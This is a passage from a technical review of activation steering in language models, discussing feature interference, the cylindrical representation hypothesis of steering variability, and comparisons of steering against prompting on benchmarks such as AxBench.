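Adding $a_1$ to an activation raises its projection on $a_1$ by 1 and lowers its projections on $a_2$ and $a_3$ by 0.5 each. Since $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$, the three projections always add up to zero, so any vector that raises one by 1 must lower the other two by 1 in total. A different vector can leave the projection on $a_2$ unchanged, but then the projection on $a_3$ falls by 1.

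Interference between two features is usually far smaller in a real model. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a dot product of about 0.016, so moving 10 units along one changes the projection on the other by only about 0.16. A change that small may well have no effect on later layers. Having too many features is therefore unlikely to explain most of the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, which followed a few broad patterns. Related features that point in similar directions are a better explanation.

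Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, use overlapping concepts to explain why the same vector works on some inputs and not others. For a given input, let $v_d$ be the difference between the current activation and one that would produce a fluent response expressing the target concept. They assume that this difference is a weighted sum of concept directions:

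$$v_d = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i$$

Moving an input's activation along $v_d$ is the best way to bring out the concept for that input. The line along $v_d$ is the axis of an imaginary cylinder around the activation. A steering vector averaged over other inputs will also have a component perpendicular to this axis. That component mostly strengthens the target concept if it points into some sectors of the cylinder's cross-section, and mostly strengthens competing concepts if it points into others. Two steering vectors can therefore make the same angle with the axis but have very different effects.

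Gao and colleagues prove that one can't reliably infer the favourable sectors from $v_d$ and the steering vector. In the three-concept example, changing the concepts by $(1, 0, 0)$ gives the difference vector $v_d = a_1$. Changing them by $(2, 1, 1)$ gives the same vector, because $2a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = a_1$, even though the competing concepts now contribute too.

This ambiguity depends on allowing any combination of concepts. If only a few concepts can change at once, the first combination is more plausible, and a nonlinear decoder of the kind Garg and colleagues describe can use this. So the proof rules out a method that uses only the two vectors, but not one that also uses sparsity.

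The experiments covered 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. When the researchers shrank the sideways part of each steering vector, the target concept took stronger steering to appear, but the text stayed coherent at higher strengths. Among pairs of inputs for the same concept, those with similar difference vectors did not need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034).

Both results fit the cylindrical account, but they also fit other explanations. The correlation could be missing because measurements of the strength at which a concept first appears are noisy. Gao and colleagues also map better and worse sectors around individual inputs, but such sectors would appear whenever moving one way helps and moving the opposite way hurts, which is true of almost any smooth response.

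Gao and colleagues don't yet offer a remedy and leave methods that adapt to each input for future work. Removing the sideways part for every input would make the text more stable, but it requires knowing the axis, which they found in their experiments by comparing the input with a version that asked for the concept. That version is already a prompt that may work without steering.

### Steering or prompting?

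Prompting easily beat the difference of means on *AxBench*, but part of that gap came from how the researchers built the vector. They also trained a single direction, ReFT-r1, both to detect a concept and to make text about it more likely. It scored 0.543 out of 2, more than double the difference of means. From the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. A more capable model follows instructions better, but doesn't necessarily respond better to an added vector.

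Those results are from early 2025, and the methods have since improved. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used a benchmark of 512 concepts: fears, moods, personas, areas of expertise and attachments to places. They built vectors from prompts with and without a prefix, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Their method steered Llama-3.1-8B towards about 95% of the concepts, while earlier methods succeeded with fewer than half.

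Much of the improvement came from changing which token supplied the activation. Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and researchers had usually taken the activation from one fixed position. The share of fears that the model could be steered towards was 9%, 10%, 12% or 75%, depending on the token used. The token that worked best for fears worked worst for moods, at 73% compared with up to 99% for the others. The new method chooses the token separately at each layer, based on how much attention it pays to the prefix, which raised the average from 49% to 78%. Most of the remaining gain came from labelling each prompt with the amount of attention instead of only whether it had the prefix.

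A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can't be steered towards a concept, especially if the researchers tried only one token position. But the 95% figure doesn't show that a single direction is enough, because Davarmanesh and colleagues added a different vector at nearly every layer. It also doesn't show that steering has caught up with prompting. The figure compares steering methods with each other and counts the concepts steered successfully, while AxBench also marks responses down for poor fluency or for ignoring the user's instruction. The vectors came from prompts that evoke the concepts.

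Steering does have advantages for adjusting how strongly something influences a decision, because the right amount is hard to specify in words. Tak and colleagues' work on fear and Sauter and Schirmer's on moral context are examples. AxBench mostly tests whether a model can bring a topic into its answer, which is easy to ask for in words.
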